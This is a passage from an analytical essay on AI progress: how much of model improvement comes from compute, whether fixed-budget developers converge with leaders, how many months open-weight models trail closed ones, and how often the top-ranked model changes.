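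The 80 to 90 percent figure rests on compute estimates that look too high. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, that run would have cost about $9 billion, nearly twice what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $390 million, which implies about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On that estimate, compute grew about 200-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 and explains roughly 1.8 of the 2.5 gain, or about 70 percent, which still makes it the largest factor.

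When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, the top model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent and 10^25.8 FLOP. That total matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 20 times less. With the lower figure, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds over Llama 2 70B, and better methods explain the rest. These corrections are rough, because revising the compute of every such model would also change the slope of 0.79.

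Some small models also look more efficient than they are. Among the major developers' models, Nvidia's Minitron 4B cleared the 15 percent threshold with the least compute. But Nvidia made it by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the compute figure leaves out the larger model's training.

The developer effects are least certain for the companies with the largest budgets. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all positive, but their margins of error are so wide that the true effects could be zero. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest estimated effects.

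The data have other limits:

- They end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. Adding the ten such models available made frontier progress less dependent on training compute.
- MMLU-Pro is one test of knowledge and reasoning. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and the spread between models of one developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.
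- The formula includes the compute of training runs but not of trials. A company with a large training run usually has a large search budget too, so some of the credit that the formula gives to compute may belong to search. Methods that work only at large scale, as the transformer's advantage partly does, also count as compute.

The 41-fold spread comes closest to showing what search can achieve. It means that two models from the same company, with the same compute and similar release dates, could score 35 and 65 percent. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning as reasons for the spread. If the spread is normal on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is equivalent to about 4.3 times the compute.

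If a developer's trials vary as much as its released models and have a normal tail, OpenAI's longer search would give it an expected advantage over MiniMax of 0.3 to 0.9 standard deviations, the same gain as from 1.5 to 3.7 times the compute. OpenAI's final runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's, so by this estimate it gained more from larger runs than from a longer search. The comparison is only suggestive, because released models have already been selected through a search and often serve different purposes.

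### When a fixed budget catches up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a developer that spends more on compute each year will eventually stop pulling further ahead. They compare this developer with one whose budget never changes. Better chips and published algorithms help both, so even the fixed budget buys more effective compute every year.

Suppose that each year this shared progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by 4, and the leader also triples the compute it buys, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. Assume also that avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is effective compute. The table sets both developers' avoidable loss to 1 at the start.

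| Years | Fixed budget | Leader | Gap | Fixed budget ÷ leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 3.45 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 30 |

The gap in loss grows at first, because the leader improves faster. Later the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, and the other developer catches up. If a is the yearly growth of the fixed budget's effective compute, b the leader's and α the scaling exponent, the gap peaks after

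ln(ln b ÷ ln a) ÷ (α × ln(b ÷ a)) years

which is 3.45 years here. The exponent matters a great deal. With the much smaller one from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling rule, Gundlach and colleagues get a peak after about ten years.

The last column of the table never stops growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument and shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. Suppose a task takes n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. A model finishes half of these tasks when n is about 0.69/ε. An error rate of 1 percent allows 69 steps, and 0.1 percent allows 693. If the leader's error rate is 5.4 times lower, it can handle tasks 5.4 times as long, even if both models are almost perfect on short ones.

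Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap shrinks to zero whatever the two growth rates are, and "mighty" if some gap remains. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, since both developers approach the same maximum. For measures without a ceiling, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. After t years the two developers have 4ᵗ and 12ᵗ times their starting compute. The first logarithm turns these into straight lines with slopes ln 4 and ln 12. After the second logarithm, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the lines. That ratio approaches 1.79, so the gap approaches ln 1.79, or 0.58.

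The gap therefore closes on a measure that rises more slowly than log log C and does not close on one that rises at least as fast, provided that the measure rises smoothly enough. Log error improves in proportion to log C, which is much faster than log log C, so the leader's advantage in log error grows by about 0.17 a year forever (in natural logarithms). The log log C threshold also applies if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, although the gap then takes longer to close.

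Whether an ability has a performance ceiling can depend on how it is used. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a fixed-budget model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and will always benefit from a better model. In chess, the win rate against people has a ceiling, and an ordinary smartphone can now beat world champions, but the strength of programs against each other may have no ceiling in practice.

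They illustrate the difference with METR's task length, the time a person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. They assume that both developers start level in March 2023, that the leader's task length doubles every seven months, and that the developer with a fixed budget moves along the same curve at 55 percent of the speed. Their constants give the following values.

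| Date | Leader's task length | Fixed budget's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed budget's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| March 2028 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

In this projection, the two developers' models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks by 2033, but the leader's model can do about seven working years of work alone, compared with less than two weeks for the other's. Fogelson and colleagues describe these values as stylized estimates, and a ten-year extrapolation of a seven-month doubling time should carry little weight as a forecast.

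The theory assumes that much of the industry's progress is shared. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers improve more slowly and the gap takes longer to close, though it still closes on a meek measure as long as some progress spreads. The theory also leaves out contests in which only rank matters. If a customer gives its whole contract to the developer of the best model, a tiny advantage can be worth as much as a large one.

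Evidence for convergence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved very close to the best models at any price. When they compared open models of a fixed size instead, the gap looked constant or growing. They call those data inconclusive.

### How far followers trail

In the example with growth of 4 and 12 times, a fixed-budget developer is 10.6 months behind the leader after two years and 21 months after four, and the delay keeps lengthening. Measured delays have stayed much shorter, which helps show that real followers do not have fixed budgets.

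Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to make AECI. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and counts the time since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 separate benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months later. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag in hacking skills.

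| What trails the closed frontier | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Capabilities Index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, Capabilities Index | January – May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, 9 public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, 8 private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
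| Open-weight models, hacking skills | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | Clark |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | Clark |

More recent figures are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 6-to-7-month lag in hacking skills in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In September the lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

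Whether the lag is growing depends on when you start measuring. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate also rose, from three months to four. But it compares an average over almost three years with one over five months, so the increase could easily be chance. The UK institute found that the lag in hacking skills had shrunk. Later in 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again. The newsletter Interconnects argued in July that the lag had fallen to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from an earlier, disputed figure of 6 to 9 months.

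Across these measurements, the lag rises and falls with individual releases and has no clear long-term trend. It has probably lengthened since its record low in early 2025, but an increase is usual after a record low.

The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice that on public ones, probably because some developers train on public tests or material close to them. The lag in everyday work may be longer still, since large closed developers have more customers and more varied data. The lag behind the best unreleased models is also longer than these figures, because Epoch AI can't score models that developers keep to themselves. Other biases make the lag look longer than it is. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers their scores.

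Some open-weight models come from large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

Models that run at home are only a little further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that someone with one top gaming chip, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical delay may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving. It has to keep improving them or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

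A steady lag in months means that followers' effective compute is growing about as fast as the leaders'. If the leaders' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, they have 2.3 times as much as followers four months behind and 5.2 times as much as followers eight months behind. The gap in spending is far larger. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was 35 times MiniMax's, though MiniMax is not the strongest follower, so this ratio is not strictly comparable with the other two. Still, followers seem to get much more capability from each dollar than leaders do, as they would if they copied much of what the leaders had paid to discover.

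### A steady lag and a growing gap

The capability gap equals the lag in months multiplied by the speed of progress, so if the lag stays the same while progress speeds up, the gap grows.

The frontier of the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. A six-month lag therefore equals 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. The measured gap in early 2026 was 8 points (90 percent interval, 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and slightly more than the 7 points Epoch AI found in October 2025. Eight points is more than a four-month lag would suggest, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once it is statistically level. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months,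 which fits the gap well.

The frontier has since sped up. The highest score in Epoch AI's May 2026 data was 159, for a version of GPT-5.5 from April, and in November Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The record rose almost 15 points in under seven months, or about 27 a year. If open-weight models still trailed by six months, the gap at that rate would be about 13 points. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also suggests an acceleration.

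A single release can also open a large score gap without changing the measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a version of GPT that was 3.4 months old. Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60, so the best closed model was 9 points ahead despite the short lag. A month later Kimi K3 scored 57, just behind the top two closed models, according to Counterpoint Research (2026).

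The effect is clearest in task length, which grows exponentially. With a doubling time of seven months, a model that trails the leader by four months can always handle tasks 67 percent as long as the leader's. The gap is 20 minutes when the leader can handle one-hour tasks and 33 hours when it can handle 100-hour tasks.

Followers also seem to lag by more time on long tasks. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* reports that METR measured Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at 58 minutes. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. The UK institute found a longer lag on extended hacking exercises than on narrow skills. Small errors compound over long tasks, as in Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, so a modest difference in reliability shows up there first.

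On tests with a maximum score, by contrast, a steady lag can look like rapid convergence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* for a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that technological leads disappear within months. Part of the fall was probably real, since it coincided with the low point in the lag around the release of R1, but gaps on tests where scores were near the maximum would have shrunk even if Chinese developers had stayed equally far behind in time.

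### Turnover among the leaders

The top spot on Chatbot Arena changes often. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, counts 21 changes in 39 months, an average stay of less than two months. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed longest, for five months. The article also reports from Stanford's *AI Index 2026* that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Arena points of one another. With a 25-point gap, users would prefer the top model to the fourth only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent in Korinek and Vipra's figures from November 2024.

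Some of these changes are noise, since a gap of a few points is within the margin of error. Arena voters may also be unable to tell two very good answers apart, which would limit how large a lead the ranking can show. But Epoch AI's index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, has a similar pattern. In its May 2026 data, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February and to OpenAI in March. The last three changes were by about one point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

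Losing first place can be expensive. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the performance of OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 percent, according to 心怡. The title of 心怡's article implies that leads get shorter as companies spend more, but its figures don't show this. They give only an average, 21 changes of leader in 39 months, and leads could have lengthened, shortened or stayed the same during that time.

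The leading companies change rank much more often than new companies join them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the top four on the Arena, and xAI was the only newcomer. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took first place in the Arena's separate ranking for website code in July 2026, but no Chinese developer had led Epoch AI's overall index.
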